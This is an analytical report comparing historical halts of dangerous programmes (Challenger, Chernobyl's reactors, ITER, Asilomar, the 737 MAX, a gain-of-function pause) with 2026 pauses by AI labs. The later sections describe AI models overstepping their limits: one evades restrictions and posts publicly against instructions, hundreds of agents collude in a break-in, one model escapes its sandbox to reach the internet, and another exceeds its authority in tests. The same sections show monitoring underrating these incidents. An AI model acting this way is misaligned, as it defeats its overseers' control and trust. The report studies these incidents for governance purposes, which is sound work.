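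Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. NASA grounded the remaining shuttles until 29 September 1988, when it resumed flights with redesigned joints. The engineers had asked to wait for warmer weather, which might have taken a day or two. Fixing the joint earlier would have taken much longer, but probably not as long as the 32 months NASA lost.

The long stop was particularly disruptive because the Shuttle was close to a monopoly. NASA had been phasing out other American rockets in its favour, so many military and commercial satellites had to wait. A project without competitors can stop without losing customers to them, but its customers have nowhere else to go, so they too will press it to continue.

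### Soviet reactors

The Soviet Union's RBMK reactors had a weakness that their designers could measure almost from the start. The water that cooled the core also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going. When more of the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and boil still more water. Engineers call the strength of this effect the void coefficient. A 1992 review for the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, reproduces a Soviet commission's finding that measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had shown since 1973 that the coefficient rose steeply as the fuel aged. The designers had accepted a high coefficient to save money by burning the fuel for longer.

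An accident at the Leningrad reactor in 1975 showed that local power surges could damage the core. The following year the designers decided to use slightly richer fuel and to add automatic controls for different parts of the core. These measures helped at first, but as the new fuel aged, the void coefficient rose back to about its earlier value. The operators at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

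According to Nuclear Engineering International, new regulations after 1975 set limits on the reactor's margin of control, which operators counted in rods. Below 26 rods they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. This was a rule for halting on a warning sign, but the operators didn't know the most important reason for it. They thought the limit was there to help them spread power evenly across the core, but it also kept the emergency shutdown system from working in reverse. They also had no continuous display of the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

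In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that when a fully raised control rod began to drop, the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly sped up. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, and as the rod dropped, the graphite pushed water out of the lower core. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about this and promised to change the design, but never did. The plants didn't adopt the precautions he had recommended in the meantime. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect would matter could never arise.

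On 26 April 1986, operators ordered a shutdown during a test at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. They had raised almost all the control rods and let the reactivity margin fall below the equivalent of 15 rods, probably without knowing its current value. As the rods fell back in, they probably added to a power surge that destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's reviewers called the rods a likely decisive factor, although they could not be certain what had started the surge.

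The Soviet programme could have dealt with the flaw without giving up its reactors. After the accident, engineers replaced the control rods, added faster ones, set a minimum power for steady running, put more absorbers in the core, and used more highly enriched fuel. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted that August that the fuel made the plants more expensive to run. That expense was small compared with the cost of the accident. For more than ten years after Leningrad, the Soviet ministries could have prevented the disaster with a fairly modest interruption.

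The Soviet reactor programme also had no independent inspector to force it to act on warnings. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. In 1975 the committee approved a safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors. Soviet rules required the report to list every way in which the design broke the safety standards. It listed none, although a later commission found several.

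### Why the designers did so little

Part of the explanation may be escalation of commitment, the tendency of people to put more into a failing decision when they are responsible for it. In the classic experiment, published in 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some students made the first choice themselves, and others were told that a predecessor had made it. They then heard how it had turned out and divided a second sum. Students gave the most to the part already chosen when they had chosen it themselves and heard that it was doing badly.

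This would suggest that whoever chose a design is the wrong person to judge a warning about it. The Soviet ministries had chosen the RBMK for Chernobyl, so a serious warning about it was also a warning about their own decision. In 1969 they dropped a gas-cooled design in favour of the RBMK because its equipment was easier to obtain, although the planning study had ranked it worst of three on engineering and economics.

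But students with imaginary money are very different from a Soviet ministry, and the designers may not have understood the danger. The Soviet commission noted that computer models good enough to predict the reactor's behaviour became available only shortly before the accident. Ignorance could well explain the weak response to Leningrad, but it is less convincing as an explanation after 1983, when the chief design engineer knew about the rods and had warned others about them.

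The disaster did not end the programme either. According to Wikipedia's *RBMK*, nine RBMKs under construction never opened, but the last undamaged reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000, and seven RBMKs remained in April 2024. The visible disaster led to design fixes but not to a general stop like the Shuttle's, presumably because the country needed the electricity.

### ITER and the French regulator

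Of the four, ITER most resembles the international AI project that MacAskill and others have proposed. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States jointly support it, largely by supplying parts. The machine is a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas inside a ring-shaped steel vessel. The vessel comes in nine sectors, which workers must weld together on site.

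Although ITER belongs to several governments, it must follow French law on nuclear safety. In 2013 ASN, the French regulator at the time, set "hold points" at which construction must pause until ASN approves further work. The third came before assembly of the tokamak. ITER applied for approval on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to examine the application.

A week before the deadline, ASN (2022) wrote to ITER's director-general that assembly could not begin. It gave a long list of reasons:

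- ITER expected more neutron radiation over the machine's life than the design allowed for.
- Its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe.
- It had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight would affect the structure holding up the machine.
- Its model of the building left out known faults, including places where the concrete base had come away from its earthquake supports.
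- The first two vessel sectors had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding might not work.

The 2013 rule put the burden of proof on the builder, so ASN only had to find that ITER had not shown the next step to be safe. It didn't claim to have proved that ITER would be dangerous. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had been expected to prove that the launch would be unsafe. Hastings-Woodhouse's board for an AI project would put the burden on the developer, as the 2013 rule does.

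Inspectors still needed to find the problems. ASN reported that ITER had not told it about defects in the vessel's welds, and that its inspectors had trouble getting all the documents they asked for during one inspection. A year later ASN criticised a "lack of safety culture" in ITER's handling of certain manufacturing defects. ITER had no commercial competitors, yet it withheld bad news from its regulator, much as one would expect a private company to do.

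Perrier (2022), speaking for ITER in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, said it could not weld the first two sectors together, a step it regarded as irreversible. Other work continued, so the halt was narrower than "assembly cannot begin" suggests, and he reported no effect on the schedule so far. ASN had urged ITER to do nothing to the defective sectors that would be hard to undo. ITER nevertheless lowered the first one into the assembly pit that May and later had to lift it out for repair.

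ITER had hoped to send its main answers within months. By the end of 2022 it had announced a further delay because of the defective sectors and corrosion in the thermal shields around them. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that assembly of the core machine restarted in September 2024 after repairs. A slide presentation by ITER (2025) attributes the halt in assembly to ASN's hold point but dates it to 2021, which can't be right if ASN refused permission only in January 2022.

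The ban on welding lasted longer than the repairs. By the end of 2024 it had been in force for nearly three years, and in its report for that year ASN still expected ITER to submit a new application in 2026. By October 2026, workers had placed six of the nine sectors in the pit and expected to install the last in mid-2027, with welding to follow, according to 24 Канал's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The regulator accounts for only part of this time, because ITER also had to replace corroded pipes and absorb delays from the pandemic, and it was changing parts of its design.

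Despite its power, the regulator doesn't seem to have simply obstructed everything. Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, counts renewed trust with the regulator among the project's successful reforms. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 ASN's successor agreed to exempt the vessel from pressurised-equipment rules that had come from fission reactors and suited it badly, while continuing to oversee it.

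Two features of the case would be hard to reproduce for AI. First, ASN had decided more than eight years earlier which step would need its approval, and the machine was far from running, so waiting added no danger. An AI project may not know which training run will produce a dangerous model, and staff may be using the model before anyone has finished examining it. Second, ASN belonged to a host country that was not the project's majority owner. Under the Intelsat for AGI draft, an American regulator would have to stop a project in which its own government held 52%.

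### The halts that nobody remembers

These programmes weaken the claim that a project would stop readily if it had no competitor. But they don't show how often a single project ignores a warning, because people remember the Shuttle and Chernobyl for their disasters. A programme could heed nineteen serious warnings out of twenty and still be known only for the one it ignored. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that NASA had called off the same Challenger launch at about one in the afternoon on 27 January, the day before the accident. If the shuttle had flown safely later that week, hardly anyone would now count this as a case of a large programme stopping when it should.

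The opposite error is also possible, because some programmes ignore warnings and avoid disaster by luck, as the Shuttle programme did on the flights before Challenger's last. Without the inquiry into the accident, the decisions to ignore those warnings would probably have stayed in NASA's files.

The four programmes were not wholly free of rivals either. The Shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites, and the Soviet Union wanted to match the West in nuclear power. This competition may have added to the pressure to continue. ITER faced the least competition, yet its managers still applied to go ahead with defective sectors. Companies with strong competitors have also carried on after a warning, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX until regulators grounded it in 2019.

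ITER's halt is publicly documented largely because the French regulator publishes annual reports on what it has refused and why. If ITER's engineers had noticed the same defects and quietly postponed the welding, there might be little public record of it. An AI project that kept its work secret would leave even less evidence of whether it had stopped.

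## Many separate operators that were told to stop

When several organisations do the same dangerous work, halting it takes more than one decision. Some may refuse, or agree and then carry on in secret. But an outsider may act when the people closest to the work won't. This section looks at three cases in which separate organisations did stop.

| Halt | Warning | Who had to stop | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
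| Recombinant DNA experiments | Biologists' fears about a new technique, without any accident | Nobody, but biologists agreed to | July 1974 to February 1975 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes within five months | Every airline that flew it | 20 months in the United States |
| Gain-of-function virus research | Accidents at US government labs | Only researchers who wanted new federal money or worked under federal contracts | October 2014 to December 2017 |

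This section includes only cases where a halt took place, so they can't show how often attempts to halt fail. Voluntary halts seem unusual. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* calls historical cases of private self-restraint rare and finds only six that somewhat resemble AI development.

### The biologists' moratorium

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA containing genes from a tumour-causing virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put his work on hold, but the rest of the field did not slow down. By the summer of 1973, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,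 1973-1980*, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* new genes for resisting an antibiotic.

Other biologists then asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 his committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) in *Science*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The committee acknowledged that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

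Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven who signed, so the people asking for a halt were stopping their own experiments. By contrast, few signers of the 2023 open letter on AI could have stopped a training run. To end the halt, Berg and colleagues proposed that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, draw up guidelines and that scientists meet early the next year to review the evidence.

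Some scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the moratorium. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reaches the same conclusion. Nobody inspected the labs, so we can't rule out a secret breach. But biologists mostly had little to gain from one, because scientists get credit for an experiment only if other people hear about it. An AI lab, however, can benefit from a secret model by using it for its own research.

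About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They decided that most of the work could resume under strict precautions, though some experiments were still too dangerous to do. James Watson, who had signed the letter but then changed his mind, voted against the recommendations, as did Cohen. In July 1976 the NIH issued its guidelines, which set precautions according to the danger of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million should survive outside the lab.

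### Why the moratorium held

Nearly all researchers followed the NIH's guidelines after 1976 because it could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. That threat doesn't explain why they stopped in 1974, since Grace notes that nobody enforced the moratorium. Biologists who depended on the NIH may have expected that rules would follow, and they certainly feared rules written by outsiders. *Trust in Science*, an article about gene editing, quotes Berg as saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". At Asilomar, a law professor frightened the scientists with a talk on who would be liable if someone got hurt, and the next day they were more willing to agree on recommendations.

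The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the field's small size also made agreement easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a small field, a vivid risk, respected scientists and the threat of government action among the conditions that favour self-restraint. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines but did, often more carefully than universities. They had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply.

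The moratorium was also fairly limited. It lasted seven months and covered a few types of experiment. The committee had kept it narrow partly so that others would accept it. Grace doubts that the same scientists would have shut down a large part of their field over a general sense of moderate danger, because they wanted to continue their work and some thought science should never be restricted. They also tended to think other people's experiments were riskier than their own. Pollack, who had first objected to Berg's work, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own research had been at stake.

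*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that dangerous research can continue safely under controls, because decades of work followed without a documented public health incident. That is weak evidence for the controls, since the dangers the biologists feared turned out to be almost non-existent. Asilomar does show that scientists may stop before anyone has been hurt, but not that the stop would have lasted if the research had continued to look dangerous.

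### The order in which regulators grounded the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX went into service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down when a sensor reading showed the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, soon knew that MCAS had played a part. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. The *Final Committee Report* from the House Transportation Committee's investigation describes an FAA analysis that predicted 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. Over the next five months Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed and killed 157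 people, bringing the total to 346.

This time other countries didn't wait for the FAA.

| Date in March 2019 | Who grounded the MAX |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines, for its own fleet |
| 11 | China, then Indonesia nine hours later |
| 12 | More than twenty authorities, including those of Singapore, Australia, Britain, India and the European Union |
| 13 | Canada, the United States and others |
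| 14 to 18 | Japan, Russia and most of the remaining countries |

On 11 March the FAA told other countries that the MAX could keep flying. On the evening of 12 March, its acting head said that the data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The EU's aviation agency also lacked data, but it grounded the aircraft, and gave its lack of direct access to the investigation as one of its reasons. The FAA wanted evidence that the MAX was unsafe, much as NASA had wanted Thiokol to prove that Challenger would fail.

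Boeing supplied that evidence the next morning. On a call with Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, it showed the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft and described a part from the wreckage that suggested MCAS could have been active. Bahrami immediately told the acting head that the FAA had to ground the fleet, and the order came at 3 p.m.

### An inspector too close to the builder

Boeing employees did some of the certification work for the FAA, an arrangement the House committee criticised, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus' A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s without simulator training. In 2015, FAA specialists in Seattle wrote that some of the new systems might require such training, but the next year the FAA agreed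 that none was necessary. The specialists did not know that Boeing had meanwhile given MCAS much more power over the aircraft.

Bahrami spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing before he returned to the FAA in 2017. He had no part in certifying the MAX, and the House Transportation Committee doesn't show that his past affected his judgement. But he told its investigators that he didn't know the details of his agency's forecast. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". That month an FAA office drafted a review that found no breach of the rules in Boeing's work on MCAS.

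The FAA's delay after the second crash mattered less than it might have, because American airlines operated only 74 of the 387 aircraft in service, and most of the others were already grounded. Each country could ban the MAX from its own airspace without asking permission, and a mistaken ban would stop only the flights that country controlled. Cautious regulators could therefore act early without risking much disruption. In a single AI project, a mistaken stop order from one government might halt everyone's work, so the members would have more reason to restrict who could issue such an order.

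Having many regulators did not help after the first 737 MAX crash, when none of them grounded the plane. If twenty regulators had each independently had even a 10% chance of grounding it, there would have been an 88% chance that at least one did. They probably weren't judging independently, because they relied heavily on what the FAA and Boeing told them. Several inspectors can make up for a slow one only if they have their own information or, as in March 2019, if the evidence becomes too public to ignore.

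### How the grounding ended, and what Airbus gained

The FAA let the MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, but China's ban lasted until January 2023. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the American, European and Canadian regulators each set out design changes and ran their own test flights. A single lenient regulator therefore could not end the halt everywhere. During the grounding, engineers also found faults unrelated to the crashes, including electrical wires too close together.

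The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. Boeing delivered 57 MAX aircraft in 2019, down from 256 in 2018, and airlines cancelled 136 more MAX orders than they placed. Airbus won 768 net orders across its whole range that year, but its deliveries rose only from 800 to 863. Even if every extra Airbus went to a Boeing customer, the increase made up for less than a third of the drop in MAX deliveries.

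Boeing had some protection during the grounding because its customers couldn't quickly get aircraft elsewhere. A halted AI lab would have less, because a rival with enough chips can serve new customers with a model it has already trained. Even so, the MAX grounding shows that competition doesn't make a long halt impossible. The aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months even though Boeing had a strong competitor, because Boeing didn't control the decision.

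### A pause for researchers who needed federal money

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or another organism new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. In 2012, two groups drew public attention by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that this led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. Two years later, accidents at government labs prompted the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to announce a broader pause.

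Under the pause described in HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the government would give no new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Work already under way on federal contracts had to stop, but pausing was voluntary for researchers who already had grants. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reports that the White House also asked researchers without federal funding to pause voluntarily.

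So the government's power depended on how it had paid for the work. Withholding money stops future research more reliably than research that is already funded, and it has no direct effect on private or foreign labs that fund themselves. It was also unclear at first which projects the pause covered. The NIH identified 18 that might fall under it, then asked the scientists in charge to assess whether they did. The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* would leave AI labs similar room to argue about which models it covered.

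Agency heads could exempt research if they found it urgently necessary for public health or national security. A halt on AI would probably need a similar exemption, but a lab could easily claim one for a model that finds security flaws before attackers do.

The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy on funding such research. Officials expected their review to take 12 months, but the pause lasted just over three years. The condition for ending it was clear, but it depended on the government finishing its own work. An AI lab that agreed to a short halt on similar terms would have reason to worry about how long it would last. Requiring a policy rather than proof that the experiments were safe also made the condition easier to meet but less reassuring.

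### Something that every operator needs

An inspector can stop many operators at once by controlling something they can't do without. Most of the biologists needed NIH grants, and airlines needed permission to fly. American AI labs can train a model without a grant or a licence, but they need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a government could stop them by controlling data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a short American pause could take advantage of the fact that most frontier development happens in the United States. Officials would first need the legal power to order a pause.

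Whoever ordered the halt would also have to check that the operators had stopped. A parked aircraft is easy to see, but a data centre that has stopped training may look much the same from outside as one that hasn't, especially if it is still serving customers. Promises are a poor substitute for inspection when operators can gain from secrecy. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme despite having joined.

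Embedded evaluators could see whether a training run had stopped if they had access to the lab's computing records as well as its offices. They might still miss a run on chips rented elsewhere. Checking chip use at every large data centre would be more reliable than checking each lab, but the companies that rent out computing power would have to cooperate.

### Evidence that everyone can see

The regulators who grounded the MAX could act without understanding its software, because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months of each other. The biologists had no accident as evidence, but they published their methods, so any expert could follow the argument about what might go wrong.

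Evidence of a misaligned model usually begins as a test result or a record on the lab's own computers, where outsiders can't examine it. The Hugging Face break-in was an exception because the victim detected it. Even public evidence can be disputed, as when FAA officials put most of the blame for the Lion Air crash on the pilots. A second crash made that explanation much harder to believe, but with AI the first incident could be a catastrophe, so waiting for a second is a bad plan.

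More inspectors would help if they could examine the original records themselves. Governments could also act before there is anything to dispute. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set cautious limits and stop before anyone trains such a system. The biologists did something similar on a small scale, but at the time they expected mainly knowledge from their experiments. Labs expect to make a great deal of money from a larger AI model, so they would probably demand stronger evidence before giving one up.

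### Operators beyond the inspector's reach

AI looks well suited to a shared stop in one respect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Some of their leaders are also more willing to discuss a slowdown than before. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers seldom led efforts to reduce the risks of AI, whereas in September 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing frontier development. But the small group of biologists in 1974 had few commercial interests to protect, and Rees thinks stronger competition and commercial pressure would now make a voluntary consensus like theirs harder to reach.

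Some of the competition is also in China, where American inspectors have no authority. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did, but this does not show that it would stop its own AI developers, because the MAX was an American aircraft that China used and did not make. Governments that use foreign AI models could ban a suspect one as quickly as China grounded the MAX, which might lead to a rollback in much of the world, but they could not stop the developer from training a successor. That would take a decision by the developer's own government, and the United States was slower than most to ground the MAX.

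*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal model to argue that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests once the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough. The paper suggests that this point may be closer than people assume, based partly on a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity and on international statements from summits in Britain and South Korea. This is rather weak evidence about what governments will do. Many people can worry about AI while their leaders worry more about losing to a rival, and governments give up much less by issuing a declaration than by halting development.

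If the United States and China came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race, each could halt its own labs and let the other verify that it had. Otherwise, an American halt would be more like the gain-of-function pause. It would bind the labs the government could reach, but foreign labs could decline to stop.

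## What AI labs did when their own models alarmed them

American inspectors can't stop a foreign lab, and as of the end of 2026 they can't order an American lab to stop training either. Several labs halted some of their own work that year, mostly after their models had misbehaved. In every case in the table, the lab itself decided to stop, without a promise from its rivals to do the same.

| Lab and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
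|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | A model kept trying to get round its restrictions | Staff's use of that model | Limited use had resumed by 20 July |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the next model was a very skilled hacker | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins at three organisations | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
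| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | At most 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | A new model exceeded its authority in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

These halts show that real labs are less reckless than the two evenly matched teams in the simplest racing model, which take no precautions. But most of the halts were short, and the labs went on selling the models they had already released. We also know only about the halts that labs disclosed, and we don't know how many warnings they looked at and dismissed.

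### A model that would not take no for an answer

The pause that OpenAI disclosed in July concerned a model built to work alone for long periods. A small group of staff had begun to use it. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that in one case the model posted on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to use only the company's internal messaging.

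OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's alignment, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of judging each step separately. It then restored limited access.

None of OpenAI's existing tests had caught these failures, which appeared only when people gave the model real work. A scheme like *Coordinated Pausing*, which responds to failed tests, would therefore have missed them. The halt was also easy, because no customer had the model yet and the staff could go back to an older one.

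### After the Hugging Face break-in

METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this incident as one of two reasons for the August pause. The other was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy that sets danger thresholds for its models.

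On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, a model practises tasks and the training rewards it for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety.

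OpenAI judged its workloads one by one and did not stop them all. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that some of Astra's training and testing met the new security standards. A significant number of other workloads had to wait until OpenAI moved them to safer systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because stopping safety research would prolong the halt.

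The second reason for the pause led OpenAI to delay and restrict Astra, but not to abandon it. OpenAI decided on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level and began releasing it two days later, reserving its most advanced hacking skills for a small group of testers.

### The September pause

The clearest case of a lab halting because of a sign of misalignment began on 20 September. An OpenAI model was learning to search for information, supposedly without access to the live internet. It got around this restriction and sent questions to another company's chatbot, including requests for other ways to reach the web.

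Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system caught the incident after about 15 minutes and that a person began examining it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and there was confusion over whether it was supposed to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

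Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the run to continue during those hours. The staff had a broken switch and an unclear procedure, and competition caused neither. An international project could easily have the same problems, and it would have more people to consult.

OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own defences to look for others. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* mentions only training and internal use as having restarted, so customers apparently kept the models they had.

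OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped. It counts getting round restrictions as misalignment, and the model had done this even though the reward signal already penalised it. OpenAI planned to start a new run with more work on alignment. This was a permanent halt for one model, where a lab that cared only about speed would probably have patched the network and continued training.

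The incident also shows how a safety case can fail. Before the run, OpenAI had argued that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first claim was false and the second was only partly true. OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services, and the monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. Reviewers had sometimes assumed that an attempt had failed because the agent didn't get the answer it was looking for. The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have to base its decisions on safety cases like this one.

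Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) quotes Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, who asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch over the problem and restart as soon as possible. OpenAI went beyond closing one gap by setting teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

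This was good security work, but it focused more on containing the model than on the model's tendency to look for a way out, and a better-contained model can still be misaligned. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so the company seems to accept that the problem will return.

The pause was also shorter than 11 days for most of the work, possibly as short as six. The 11 days are counted from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run, but it decided on the wider pause afterwards and announced it on 25 September.

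### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, news outlets reported that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Like Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, the researchers objected before a planned date, but this time the people in charge gave way. It probably helped that OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. The company could keep selling that product while it held back an improvement to it, which is much easier than holding back its only product.

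### Anthropic's halts

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. On 31 August, it reported in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skill. It said it had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise.

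Suspending the hacking tests stopped the activity that had caused the harm. But hacking tests are also a way of finding warning signs, so a lab knows less about its models while the tests are suspended. It would be safer to suspend the use of the models as well.

The postponements that Amodei announced on 30 November were broader, and each had its own condition. Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, and going ahead depended on progress by January. General release of new frontier models would resume once the company's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were good enough. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while staff tested it further and strengthened the controls on it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the last two postponements but wrongly applies the six weeks to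 the release. Such errors can make it hard for the public to follow what has stopped.

Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also set up new computing systems to protect its models' weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

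Anthropic also carried on with its business. Tech Trenches points out that the company released updated versions of its leading models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

The 14-day waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic may use a new model for safety, security and alignment work from the first day. The period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, though he says Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

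Anthropic had delayed models before. In February 2025, members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Amodei postponed the release even though rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

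People rarely hear about false alarms, and this one caused a delay of less than a week. A year later, Anthropic held back a much stronger model, Mythos, from February to June because it thought the model was too dangerous for the public.

Most of Anthropic's halts were responses to the danger that people might misuse or steal a model, not to signs that a model had aims of its own. They therefore provide little evidence of what Anthropic would do if it discovered that its best model was deceiving it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he leaves that judgement to Anthropic.

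### Meta delayed a model, and Google kept releasing them

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. He cited the delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown, saying a company can pause when it needs to. The delay supports his argument only if companies recognise when they need to pause, and Meta had attributed its own model's break-in to a faulty test set-up.

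Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next pretraining run. Google may have paused some work without saying so, and its new models may well have been safe enough to release. Still, customers could choose a newer model from Google while Anthropic held back its own.

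OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives its September pause as an example. A single project with one set of standards would remove that uncertainty.

### How long the warning signs went unnoticed

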